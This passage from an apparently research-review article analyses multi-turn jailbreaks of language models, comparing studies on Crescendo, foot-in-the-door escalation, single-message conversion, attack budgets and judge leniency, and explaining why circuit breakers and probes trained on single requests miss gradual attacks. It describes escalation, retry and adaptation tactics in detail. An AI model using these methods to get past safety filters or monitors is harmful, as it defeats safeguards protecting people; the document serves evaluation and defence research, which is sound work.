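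The suggested explanation is that no single question contains an obvious sign of harm, so the model's representations stay in the region for harmless text. The model complies, its answer becomes part of the history, and the next question builds on it. By the last turn, the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer, but its representation of that answer still resembles ordinary conversation. The sentence about two spoonfuls of ancho would look like a leak if it followed a demand for the secret recipe, but it looks like a cooking tip after a chat about the founder's mornings.

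### One long message, and hidden replies

Markers in a chat model's input show which words came from the user and which from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the markers from the history by pasting the whole conversation, apart from the final answer, into one user message. The probe results were nearly identical. When they had the hardened model write a new answer to the pasted version, the jailbreak succeeded in four of the five cases, and the model refused only the one about firearms.

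The earlier replies had much the same effect when they appeared to come from the user, which makes it less likely that Crescendo depends on a model's trust in its own words. Pasting in the replies isn't a practical attack in itself, because somebody first has to supply them, though other researchers have developed ways to convert whole dialogues into single prompts.

The researchers then restored the normal format but masked the model's earlier replies, so that only the user's questions could influence the representation of the final answer. In some conversations, the probe labelled more of the answer as harmful, which suggests that the replies had been making it look less harmful. In others, masking changed little, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the effect there came mostly from the user's questions.

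In the restaurant example, masking would hide the assistant's account of the tomatoes and anchovies but leave the customer's friendly questions about the founder. If those questions are enough to make the last answer look like a cooking tip, then deleting or cleaning up the assistant's earlier replies would not be a reliable defence.

### What a defence learns from single requests

Zou and colleagues expected circuit breakers to work against unfamiliar attacks because they thought the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If so, a defence would need to cover only the harmful outputs, not every way of asking for them. The test with more and fewer turns counts against this premise, because the representation of the same output changed with the preceding text.

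The rerouting loss was applied to representations from single requests and answers, so the model learned to break off when its internal state resembled those examples. Late in a Crescendo conversation that resemblance is weaker, so the circuit breaker may never activate. Zou and colleagues had seen a related weakness. When they trained on one category of harm and tested on another, protection depended heavily on how similar the two categories were.

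A probe that monitors a deployed model can have the same problem. Zou and colleagues also tested probes that stopped an answer as soon as one token looked harmful. On five single-turn tests with Llama 3 8B, the better probe cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe would get a weaker signal late in a conversation, though they did not test a probe as a defence. The probe might still catch the answer, because one flagged token is enough to stop it.

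Other researchers have found the same gap. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a paper on private data held by AI agents, finds that a probe for single messages does not transfer directly to conversations and proposes tracking how the model's representations change from turn to turn.

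### How much five conversations can show

The evidence for the explanation is much narrower than the evidence that Crescendo works. It comes from five hand-made conversations and two versions of one small model, the original and a retrained copy. All five attacks succeeded, so there are no failed attacks to compare them with, and it is unknown whether the representations also drift when the model refuses at the end.

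Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have detected some other difference between the training examples and the Crescendo conversations. For example, the harmless examples came largely from a collection of ordinary instructional chats, so a probe could have learned to recognise the style of those chats, which a long friendly conversation resembles more than one blunt question does. The probes' very high accuracy doesn't rule this out. The paper also describes randomly splitting a dataset in which each token is a separate example. If tokens from the same answer ended up on both sides of the split, the accuracy figures would be too high.

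The study also lacks a control for length. The researchers could have put an unrelated conversation before the plain harmful request to separate the effect of Crescendo's questions from that of any earlier text. If the probe then also labelled fewer tokens as harmful, the content of the Crescendo turns would matter less than it seems. In Red Queen's filler test, GPT-4o kept refusing a direct request repeated over three turns. This suggests that extra turns alone do little, but the test measured only the model's behaviour, not its internal representations.

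The drift in the model's representations may accompany compliance without causing it. Researchers could test this by moving the representations back towards the harmful region during a Crescendo conversation and checking whether the model then refuses.

### Does the model fail to detect the harm, or fail to act on it?

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) dispute the idea that these attacks work by hiding the harm from the model. They studied three attacks, including Crescendo, on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each attack, they took the average difference between the model's representations of conversations with a harmful goal and those with a harmless goal as a "harmfulness direction".

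They then measured how well this direction separated new harmful conversations from harmless ones at different stages. Separation was weak in the early turns and much better in the later ones. It was best when the model had the full history, and removing the history or compressing it into one message generally made it worse. As a rough stand-in for refusal, the researchers used a second direction that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. It was only weakly related to the harmfulness direction. They conclude that information about the harm builds up during the conversation, but that the model's refusal does not follow it closely.

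This result and the Microsoft study's seem to conflict because the two teams measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the final answer with a probe trained on single requests. Husieva and Alvarez read the end of the user's message, before the model had answered, and got their best results from a direction learned from whole attack conversations. A late Crescendo conversation could well contain clear signs of harm that a probe trained on single requests does not recognise, which would fit both results.

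The cause is still disputed. Husieva and Alvarez show that a researcher can extract the difference from the model's numbers, but not that the model uses it. They suggest that later messages may simply be more explicit. Their harmless test goals also included questions about Napoleon's invasion of Russia and the location of the Hollywood Walk of Fame, so a difference in topic could make those conversations easy to separate from the harmful ones. Their study, like Microsoft's, does not establish causes.

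*HARC* gives some support to the view that a model can detect harm without refusing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's directions for harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers, which fits its finding that the DAN prompt weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal.

In *One Word at a Time*, Arif, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a decline that looks more like Bullwinkel and colleagues' result. Their attack gets the model to give a series of one-word replies about a harmful goal before asking for a full answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the representations moved steadily away from the refusal direction as these replies accumulated. But this attack states its harmful goal in the first message, so innocent wording can't explain the decline. The accumulated cooperation may itself weaken refusal.

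Arif and colleagues found the same decline along a "safety direction", but this is weaker evidence because they derived that direction from the difference between safe and harmful answers to the same kinds of attack. Successful attacks should therefore score low on it. The attack was also much less effective on larger models. It succeeded on 68.1% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B and 14.0% to Qwen2.5 72B when no text was inserted on the model's behalf, so an explanation based on an 8B model may not apply to the largest ones.

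### When the model reasons first

Reasoning before an answer gives a model another chance to notice where a conversation is going, but it also puts a lot of text between the request and the answer. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, exploited this by having models work through long, harmless puzzles before responding to a harmful request. In open reasoning models, the internal refusal signal weakened as the reasoning grew longer, and attention shifted away from the harmful part of the request, an effect the researchers call refusal dilution.

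Zhao and colleagues' attack doesn't need a Crescendo-style conversation, but it is relevant to the missing control for length. If harmless puzzles can weaken refusal, some of Crescendo's effect may come from the amount of harmless text rather than its relevance to the goal. Unlike the Crescendo studies, their study also intervened on the models' internals, which makes its causal claim stronger.

A model can also identify the harm in its reasoning and still give a harmful answer. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, 2026) tested three small reasoning models in 15-turn conversations and judged the reasoning and the answer separately. In up to 13.8% of turns, Qwen-4B-Thinking gave a harmful answer after reasoning that the judges considered safe. Often that reasoning had explicitly discussed the need to refuse. The judges were three small open models, so the exact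 rate is uncertain. Still, such cases are hard to explain if an attack works only when the model doesn't notice the harm. However, written reasoning is an imperfect record of what produces an answer, and the model's internal representations might not match it.

### Persona drift

Another possibility is that a long conversation changes the character the model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's representations while it acted as its ordinary helpful assistant and while it played hundreds of other characters. The average difference between the two sets of representations gave them an axis with the ordinary assistant at one end.

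In one experiment, the first turn asked the model to adopt a character and answer an unrelated question, and the second turn made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of this axis, the more often the second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful answers very rarely followed first answers close to the assistant end.

Over longer conversations, the models drifted furthest when a simulated user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own consciousness, and stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. Drift on this axis therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just asked, and less on a build-up over many turns.

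Persona drift is probably a poor explanation for attacks that proceed through factual questions. Lu and colleagues found that technical questions and practical how-to requests kept models in the assistant role. In one case, they told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of illegal financial tips, and it answered several unethical questions. After a series of requests for ordinary explanations, it moved back towards the assistant role, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials.

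Questions about how the founder made her sauce are also requests for explanations, so they should keep the assistant in its usual role. It could give away the recipe simply by being helpful in its usual way. Lu and colleagues' remedy, which stops the representations from moving too far from the assistant end, cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss of general ability. If Crescendo leaves the model in its usual role, this remedy should be much less effective against it. Lu and colleagues did not test this, and all three models they studied ran without reasoning.

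## Order, length and separate turns: which of them matters

A multi-turn attack differs from a direct request in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference makes it succeed. Suppose a customer gets the founder's sauce recipe out of the restaurant's assistant in five messages. Five attempts may work better than one just because they give the customer more chances, or a long chat on any subject may make the assistant less cautious. The order may matter, because each question asks for only a little more than the last. Or the content alone may be enough, in which case the customer could have sent all five questions in one message.

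Researchers can test each explanation with an experiment. To test attempts and length, they can keep the number of messages fixed and change their content. To test order, they can shuffle the same questions. To test separate turns, they can merge the messages into one. Researchers have tried all of these, though rarely with everything else held constant.

### Foot-in-the-door

The idea that order matters is known in social psychology as the foot-in-the-door effect. In 1966, Freedman and Fraser found that people who had first displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one. *Foot In The Door* (2024) applied this to language models and explained it by self-perception theory, which holds that people form their attitudes partly by interpreting their own behaviour. Someone who has agreed to a small request therefore tends to agree again, to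 stay consistent.

*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attack based on the same idea. A helper model writes requests that escalate from harmless to harmful, and the target answers them one by one. If the target refuses, the software deletes the refused request, as Crescendo's does, and tries a smaller step or gets the target to revise its previous answer. On JailbreakBench, the attack succeeded on an average of 94% of requests across seven models, and on 88% with GPT-4o. It used about 16 queries per request.

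In the same tests, the best single-message attack averaged 75%, while two other multi-turn attacks averaged 59% and 28%, so spreading a request over several turns doesn't guarantee an advantage.

The psychological name describes the pattern of requests better than it explains the results. A language model can be consistent only with the text of the conversation, and who wrote that text may not matter much. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' pasted-history test, Crescendo still mostly worked when the earlier replies appeared to come from the user.

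### Escalation against persistence

Li and colleagues' *SoK* paper is mainly a survey, but they also tested whether extra attempts and extra turns are enough on their own to jailbreak a model. They attacked four models with the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. One attacker sent each plain request once. A persistent attacker reworded it after each refusal, up to ten times. A third used Weng and colleagues' software with a limit of ten turns. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as a success if any answer scored at least 4.

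| Target model | Direct request | Persistent rewording | Foot-in-the-door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added two to six percentage points to the direct request, and foot-in-the-door added 39 to 62. Li and colleagues conclude that how an attacker organises a conversation seems to have an effect beyond that of the amount of context.

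The persistent attacker may have been a weak comparison, however. The paper describes persistence as a multi-turn interaction, so the model's refusals apparently stayed in the conversation history. A model that can see five of its own refusals has a strong pattern of refusing to follow. Weng and colleagues' software avoids this by removing refused requests.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of answering each rewording, ten rewordings would succeed on

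1 − (1 − 0.12)^10 ≈ 72%

of the requests, almost exactly the rate that foot-in-the-door achieved. For Llama-3.3-70B the same calculation gives 40%, against a measured 44%. Ten fresh attempts would do worse than this in practice, because requests differ in difficulty. But the experiment has no condition with ten fresh conversations, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from escalation and how much from the accumulated refusals.

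The two kinds of conversation also differed in other ways. A refusal is usually shorter than a helpful answer, so ten persistent turns probably contained much less text than ten escalating ones. The escalating requests also had different content as well as a different order, and the software could prompt the target to revise an answer that was too cautious. The result is good evidence that the whole foot-in-the-door procedure works better than persistence, but weaker evidence about which part is responsible.

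The baselines are also surprisingly high. GPT-4o answered 12% of the direct requests here but only 1% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, which used the same benchmark. A more lenient judge could explain the gap, and it would probably raise the figures for the other two attackers too. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the percentages.

### Rising, repeated and shuffled questions

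Li and colleagues isolated order more carefully in a second test. They took 50 final requests from AdvBench and put a fixed number of preparatory questions before each one, drawn from a collection graded by harmfulness. The questions grew steadily more harmful in one version, were all mild in another, and had their harm levels in random order in the third.

| Target model | Rising harm | Mild questions only | Random order |
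|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |

On Llama-3, asking questions in order of increasing harm succeeded on 41 of the 50 requests, compared with 23 for mild questions and 24 for random order. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The mild questions took the same number of turns and the shuffled ones covered the same range of harm, so neither the number of turns nor the presence of harmful questions can explain the result.

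Li and colleagues write that the rising order was strongest on every model, but their table shows it clearly beating both alternatives only on Llama-3. It tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. On Gemma-2-9B, it led random order by three requests out of 50.

The attack succeeded nearly every time on Mistral and Qwen2 whatever the order, which explains some of the ties. On the Vicuna models, mild questions worked well and shuffled ones did badly. A very harmful question near the start may have drawn a refusal, which then stayed in the history and made the next refusal more likely. If so, random order failed on these models for much the same reason as persistence, and a rising order helps partly because it avoids early refusals. The paper doesn't report how often the models refused along the way, which would settle whether this happened.

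The size of the last step is another possible cause. The most harmful preparatory question always comes right before the final request in a rising sequence, but only occasionally in a random one. The test therefore doesn't show whether the whole sequence mattered or only the last step.

The order test also differs from the attacks that start with history. Li and colleagues sampled the preparatory questions at random, and they don't say that the questions were related to the final request. In the restaurant example, this would be like asking for increasingly private facts about the staff before asking for the sauce recipe. TombRaider and Crescendo build up information about the topic itself, and the order test gives little evidence of how much that adds.

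### What people achieved by hand

Human attackers can combine escalation with persistence and change tactics whenever one fails. In a 2024 Scale AI study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. One version used the circuit breakers described in the previous section. Using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, the team compared the testers with six automated single-turn attacks.

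| Defence | Human testers | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main claim is that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks broke less than 10% of the time. This is true of latent adversarial training and Cygnet, but not of circuit breakers, which held up better against people, or DeRTa, which was already fairly weak against automated attacks. Cygnet's 0% success rate under automated attack comes from its developers' own tests and isn't directly comparable.

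Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers might try the same one. They could send any number of messages and choose among three temperature settings. At least one other person reviewed each apparent success, and GPT-4o then checked it again. The Scale AI team published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 user messages, an average of about 5.4 per conversation.

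About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. But the testers were free to choose how many turns to use, and nobody had to try with only one, so we can't conclude that they needed several. The Scale AI team warns against treating its results as a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks. The human and automated attackers differed in time, cost and skill as well as in the number of turns, and some of the automated attacks could use the model's parameters, which the testers could not see.

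Of the 124 successful attacks on circuit breakers, testers labelled 40 as mainly a direct request and 32 as mainly gradual escalation, a series of turns that each seemed harmless. They labelled only the main tactic, so a "direct request" may have had other messages around it. Still, a person with half an hour, no limit on messages and a choice of temperatures can make many attempts, and some of these successes may owe more to that than to careful build-up. As Zhang and colleagues point out, one attack can outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget.

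### The same conversations in one message

The Scale AI team suggested that future work either limit testers to one message or condense each of their conversations into a single message. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *One-Shot is Enough*. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), uses fixed rules to combine all the user's messages in a conversation into one and leaves out the model's replies. They made three versions of each of the 537 conversations and tested them on four models. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1.

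| Target model | Original conversation | One message (range of three versions) | Best of the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The last column, which Ha and colleagues emphasise, compares the most harmful of three one-message answers with a single answer from the conversation. On that measure, one message does better than the conversation on every model, by up to 17.5 percentage points. Individually, the one-message versions did better than the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. Their average success rate across the four models was 78.5%, against 76.8% for the conversations.

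The roughly unchanged success rate is important because skilled people developed these conversations over several turns, yet most of the effect remained without the separate turns and the original replies. The single messages were also about 60% shorter than the full conversations, at roughly 1,100 tokens instead of 2,700, which counts against the idea that a long context weakens the model's refusals.

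The conversion made the most severe answers, those with the highest possible StrongREJECT score, rarer in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini they fell from 31.7% of answers to between 15.6% and 22.9%, even though the ordinary success rate hardly changed. A real conversation may therefore get more complete help from a model than the converted version does, a difference that would not show up with a single threshold at 0.25.

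Two features of the test make the conversations look less effective than they would be in real attacks. The testers had written their messages for other models, and Ha and colleagues replayed them unchanged, so a later message might not fit the new target's previous reply. The same mismatch probably weakened Red Queen's fixed messages when Lempinen and colleagues replayed them. The scoring also favored single messages, because the judge scored only the last reply in a conversation, but scored one long reply to all the questions for a single message. In the sauce example, only the single long reply would contain the whole recipe.

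With M2S, the target model still answers the questions in sequence, so by the time it reaches the last one, it has already answered the earlier ones in the same reply. The experiment therefore tests whether the attacker has to send separate messages, but not whether the model has to have produced the earlier material itself.

Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, let through 66.1% of the original conversations but only 57% to 59% of the single messages in any one version, so it was somewhat better at spotting the harm when everything was in one message. Ha and colleagues also report the opposite result, that single messages get past the filter more easily, but this again depends on taking the best of three versions for each conversation, which passed in 71.0% of cases.

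### Changing only the format

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) came closer to varying only the format in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They hid harmful requests behind a word-substitution code, then sent nearly identical text either as one message or split across several. On average across eight models, the attack succeeded in 21.0% of cases as a single message and 24.1% as several.

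The average difference is small, but some models show larger differences, in opposite directions. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message. Of those that worked on GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only over several turns. Testing Claude 3 Opus with single messages alone would have missed many of its failures. Red Queen's stories had similarly mixed results.

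The sample was small, with 382 cases spread over all eight models, and the Claude percentages could come from as few as 12 successful attacks. Some models also had trouble decoding the requests. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the attacks that a model understood, the success rates rose to 28.7% for one message and 36.1% for several. A coded request cut into pieces is also quite unlike a conversation about history, in which each answer gives the attacker something to build on. The study is therefore a fairly clean test of splitting a text, but it did not test what a real exchange adds.

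*David vs. Goliath* (2026) also compared one-message and multi-turn attacks, using reinforcement learning to train one AI agent to attack another. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The one-message attacker had a larger token budget but settled on messages of about 70 tokens, much like the multi-turn attacker's. Neither extra length nor extra turns seem to have helped much in that setting.

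### Does success rise with the number of turns?

In *MultiBreak*, by contrast, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-message attacks on the same goals, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. They built a collection of 10,389 attack dialogues of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Language models wrote the dialogues, and the researchers repeatedly retrained these models on the dialogues that worked best.

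The comparison is not a fair test of separate turns. A different attack generator, ADV-LLM, wrote the single messages, so the two sets differ in style and quality as well as format. The dialogues also had an advantage because they were selected for success. To enter the collection directly, a dialogue had to succeed in at least 75% of the combinations of test model and judge. The researchers describe no such filter for the single messages.

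The dialogues are grouped by number of turns, and the groups contain different goals, so six-turn dialogues may look stronger because of their goals rather than their length. Song and colleagues also highlight gains of up to 44.8% in the five categories where single messages did worst. Categories chosen for their low scores would tend to improve in almost any second measurement, because some of them will have scored low by chance.

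A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix avoids the filter. Song and colleagues used their trained generators to turn 50 new harmful prompts into dialogues, then compared the dialogues with the original prompts.

| Target model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

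The dialogues still had an advantage, but it was much smaller, and more turns did not reliably help. On Llama 3.1 8B, the longer dialogues did worse than the shorter ones. The same model gave harmful answers to 63% to 68% of the dialogues in the main collection, depending on the judge. The new goals may have been harder, but the contrast suggests that much of the main collection's strength comes from selection. Even this experiment compares a specially written attack with an ordinary prompt, so the gain could come from better persuasion rather than the turns.

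All of these percentages depend on unreliable judges. When people checked a sample of answers from the DeepSeek model, they agreed with one automatic judge, based on a GPT model, in only 13.4% of cases. The other judge, Llama Guard, wrongly flagged 60% of DeepSeek's harmless answers. The researchers also tried a separate set of dialogues on GPT-5, and Llama Guard counted 32.4% of the attempts as successes while GPT-4o mini counted 54.9%. For Red Queen's dialogues on GPT-5, the figures were 0.9% and 51.1%. GPT-5 was evidently not immune to multi-turn attacks, but these figures don't show how vulnerable it was.

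### What separate turns add

A conversation lets the attacker adapt to each answer. In another part of *SoK*, Li and colleagues came close to measuring how much this helps. They compared three versions of one automated attack, each limited to seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed a fixed plan, the second chose among several plans according to a score, and the third had a language model read the whole conversation and decide what to do. Their success rates were 54%, 64% and 82% on GPT-4o, and 27%, 34% and 47% on the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash.

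Adapting to the target therefore seems to help considerably, though the two more flexible versions also had more plans to choose from. Still, the fixed plan worked on more than half of the requests to GPT-4o. *SEMA* (2026) uses an even less adaptive attacker, which plans every message before the conversation starts and never reads the target's replies. It had the highest success rates in its comparison when each attack had a single attempt. However, that attacker had been trained with rewards, so it may have adapted during training instead.

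In a conversation, the target also supplies information that the attacker lacks. The customer who wants the sauce recipe doesn't know that it contains a smoked pepper, and so can't ask for a substitute until the assistant mentions it. Someone who already has the transcript can put all the questions into one message, and the M2S results suggest that this will often work about as well as the conversation.

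The order tests fit this account reasonably well. If a question goes too far too soon, the model may refuse, and the attacker then loses both the information and the cooperative history the next question would have used. Starting with mild questions lowers that risk on a model that refuses readily, such as Llama-3, and matters less on a model that answers nearly everything.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving three groups of attackers the same goals and the same number of queries. The first group would hold ordinary conversations. The second would send each message in a fresh chat, but could read each answer before writing the next message. If the second group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from adapting to the answers and not from the accumulated history. The third group would send each of the first group's conversations as a single message to a model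 that had not received them before. None of the studies here includes all three conditions.

The Scale AI testers' successful attempts took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Ha and colleagues then used simple rules to convert the finished conversations into single prompts, with no further work from the testers.

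## MT-JailBench: how budgets and judges change success rates, and how recent models fare

Weng and colleagues measured an 88% success rate for their foot-in-the-door attack on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues ran the same software against GPT-4o with the same 100 requests and measured 71%. Both figures can be right because the teams used different judges and may have allowed different numbers of retries.

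Two different attacks are even harder to compare because their developers usually choose different requests, helper models and message limits. They also define success differently. TombRaider's reviewers required real harm in today's society, while MultiBreak's two automatic judges often disagreed about the same answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety but did not pool their results because the methods differed too much for an average to be meaningful.

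### One attack, several success rates

These effects can be large. Suppose a tester tries one attack on the assistants of 100 restaurants, each told to keep a recipe secret. After one conversation with each, 20 give the full recipe, 30 list the ingredients without amounts, 20 talk about the dish in general terms, and 30 refuse. A strict judge that counts only full recipes would give a success rate of 20%, while a lenient one that counts every answer on the topic would give 70%.

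Now suppose the tester keeps the strict judge but allows ten conversations with each assistant. If every assistant has a 20% chance of giving away its recipe in each conversation, the success rate rises to

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 89%.

But the assistants may differ, as the requests did in the past-tense experiment. If half of them comply in 40% of conversations and the other half never comply, one conversation each would still jailbreak about 20 assistants, but ten conversations each would jailbreak only about 50.

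More attempts also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose the strict judge wrongly passes 5% of the answers that contain no full recipe. With one conversation each, this adds about four false successes to the 20 real ones. With ten conversations, each of the 50 assistants that never give a full recipe has a 40% chance of at least one false success, which adds about 20 to the 50 real ones. The tester would report a rate of 70%, and more than a quarter of those successes would be false.

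### Five attacks under the same limits

MT-JailBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, is a program that runs multi-turn attacks under the same conditions. They used it to compare five published attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Two are Crescendo and foot-in-the-door. Chain of Attack plans a series of messages that get closer in meaning to the goal. ActorBreaker, from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, approaches the goal through people and things connected with it. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan and revise the conversation. The same open model, Qwen2.5 32B, wrote the messages for all five attacks, so none had the advantage of a better model.

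Each attack ran with a large and a small budget. The large budget allowed up to 50 messages to the target per request, with retries and alternative plans based on the original papers. For example, X-Teaming could try ten plans per request and ActorBreaker could try five. The small budget allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn, and one plan with no restarts. Both budgets limited each conversation to five turns.

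Zhang and colleagues first scored each attack with its own judge. They then counted only answers that three judges all accepted. Two of these judges, taken from Chain of Attack and foot-in-the-door, give a yes-or-no verdict. The third, adapted from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, uses a five-point scale. The table shows the success rates with GPT-4o as the target.

| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, large budget | Three judges, small budget |
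|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Chain of Attack ranks first in the first column and third in the last, while Crescendo rises from fourth to first. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate falls from 81.1% under the most generous conditions to 11.3% under the strictest.

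With the smaller budget, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 34 percentage points and X-Teaming's by 16, presumably because neither could switch to a new plan after a failure. Crescendo's rate rose by five points, or eight requests out of 159, but having fewer attempts is unlikely to be the reason. Chance could easily produce a change of that size if the researchers repeated the test, so small gaps between attacks mean little.

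The budget can change which attack looks best even when the judges stay the same. By the three-judge standard, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all four target models with the large budget, but only on GPT-5 with the small one. A company might care more about the results for ten messages if it is worried about casual misuse, or the results for 50 or more if it is worried about determined attackers. Both budgets had the same five-turn limit, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of longer conversations.

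### What a lenient judge lets through

The judge made an even bigger difference to foot-in-the-door. With its own judge and the large budget, the attack succeeded on 86.8% of requests to GPT-4o, close to Weng and colleagues' original result. With the three judges together, the success rate was only 17.6%. Crescendo's rate fell by nine percentage points; it already used the five-point scale.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can fit that attack too closely. In the small-budget test, the foot-in-the-door judge accepted more than twice as many foot-in-the-door answers as the Chain of Attack judge did. But the Chain of Attack judge is fairly lenient too. Its instructions include an example, counted as a jailbreak, in which the model apologises, declines, and then offers something on the topic with a warning that such acts are illegal.

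The three-judge standard used GPT-4o for all three judges, with different instructions for each, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people would be.

The standard may also underrate attacks that came with a lenient judge. An attack can stop as soon as its own judge reports a success, so foot-in-the-door may often have stopped at a partial answer that a few more messages would have improved. Rerunning it with the strict judge guiding the conversation would be a fairer test.

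### The wording of the messages matters most

Zhang and colleagues next tested which part of an attack contributes most to its success. They divided each attack into software that writes the messages, software that revises failed messages, and software that decides whether to continue, retry or start again. They began with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with its equivalent from another attack. Changing how the software wrote messages accounted for most of the variation in success rates, and Crescendo's own method worked best. The other two parts made moderate differences.

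Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the target's replies, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may explain why the first two succeed more often. That explanation would fit Li and colleagues' finding that an attack worked better when a model read the whole conversation before choosing the next step.

The evidence comes from a single target, GPT-4o. The researchers also had to simplify several parts to make them interchangeable. Foot-in-the-door, for instance, lost one of its two ways of revising a message. Some parts may have done badly because they didn't fit well with the rest of Crescendo.

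A further test compared two ways of adding variety over as many as 15 runs per request. X-Teaming's method prepares a different plan for each run, while Crescendo's keeps one general approach and relies on random variation in the wording. Crescendo's method reached a high success rate within the first few runs, but X-Teaming's gradually caught up, and the two were about equal by 15 runs. A researcher who stopped after three could conclude that Crescendo's method was much better.

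### Does a judged success mean useful help?

Even a strict judge may accept an answer that is of little use to anyone. In *Speak Easy* (ICML 2025), Chan, Ri and colleagues studied which qualities make an answer harmful in the hands of an ordinary person. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of ten harmful answers in 16 versions, covering every combination of four qualities: whether the answer was actionable (had clear steps), informative (had relevant details), coherent and concise.

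Twenty people then rated the versions. Informativeness had the strongest influence on how harmful an answer seemed, with a weight of 0.45 in the researchers' statistical model. Actionability had a weight of 0.11, and the other two qualities had almost no influence. Chan and colleagues combined the first two into a measure called HarmScore:

HarmScore = (1 − refused) × √(actionability × informativeness)

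Here "refused" is 1 if the answer contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals and 0 otherwise. The printed formula reverses this term, but the text explains it correctly. The other two values run from 0 to 1 and come from small models the researchers trained for the purpose.

Because the formula multiplies the two qualities, an answer needs both to score well. Suppose the restaurant's assistant describes all the founder's ingredients in detail but gives no steps, and scores 0.9 for informativeness and 0.1 for actionability. Its HarmScore is 0.3, while a simple average would be 0.5. The list of refusal phrases is a weakness, because an assistant that apologised and then gave the full recipe would score zero.

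Chan and colleagues applied the measure to their own attack, which breaks a request into simpler questions and asks them in several languages. Compared with direct requests to GPT-4o, the attack raised the average success rate on four test sets from 9.2% to 55.5%, and the average HarmScore from 0.18 to 0.76. The individual answers were often not actionable until the researchers combined them. A judge given only one answer would have underestimated the harm, as with the sauce recipe.

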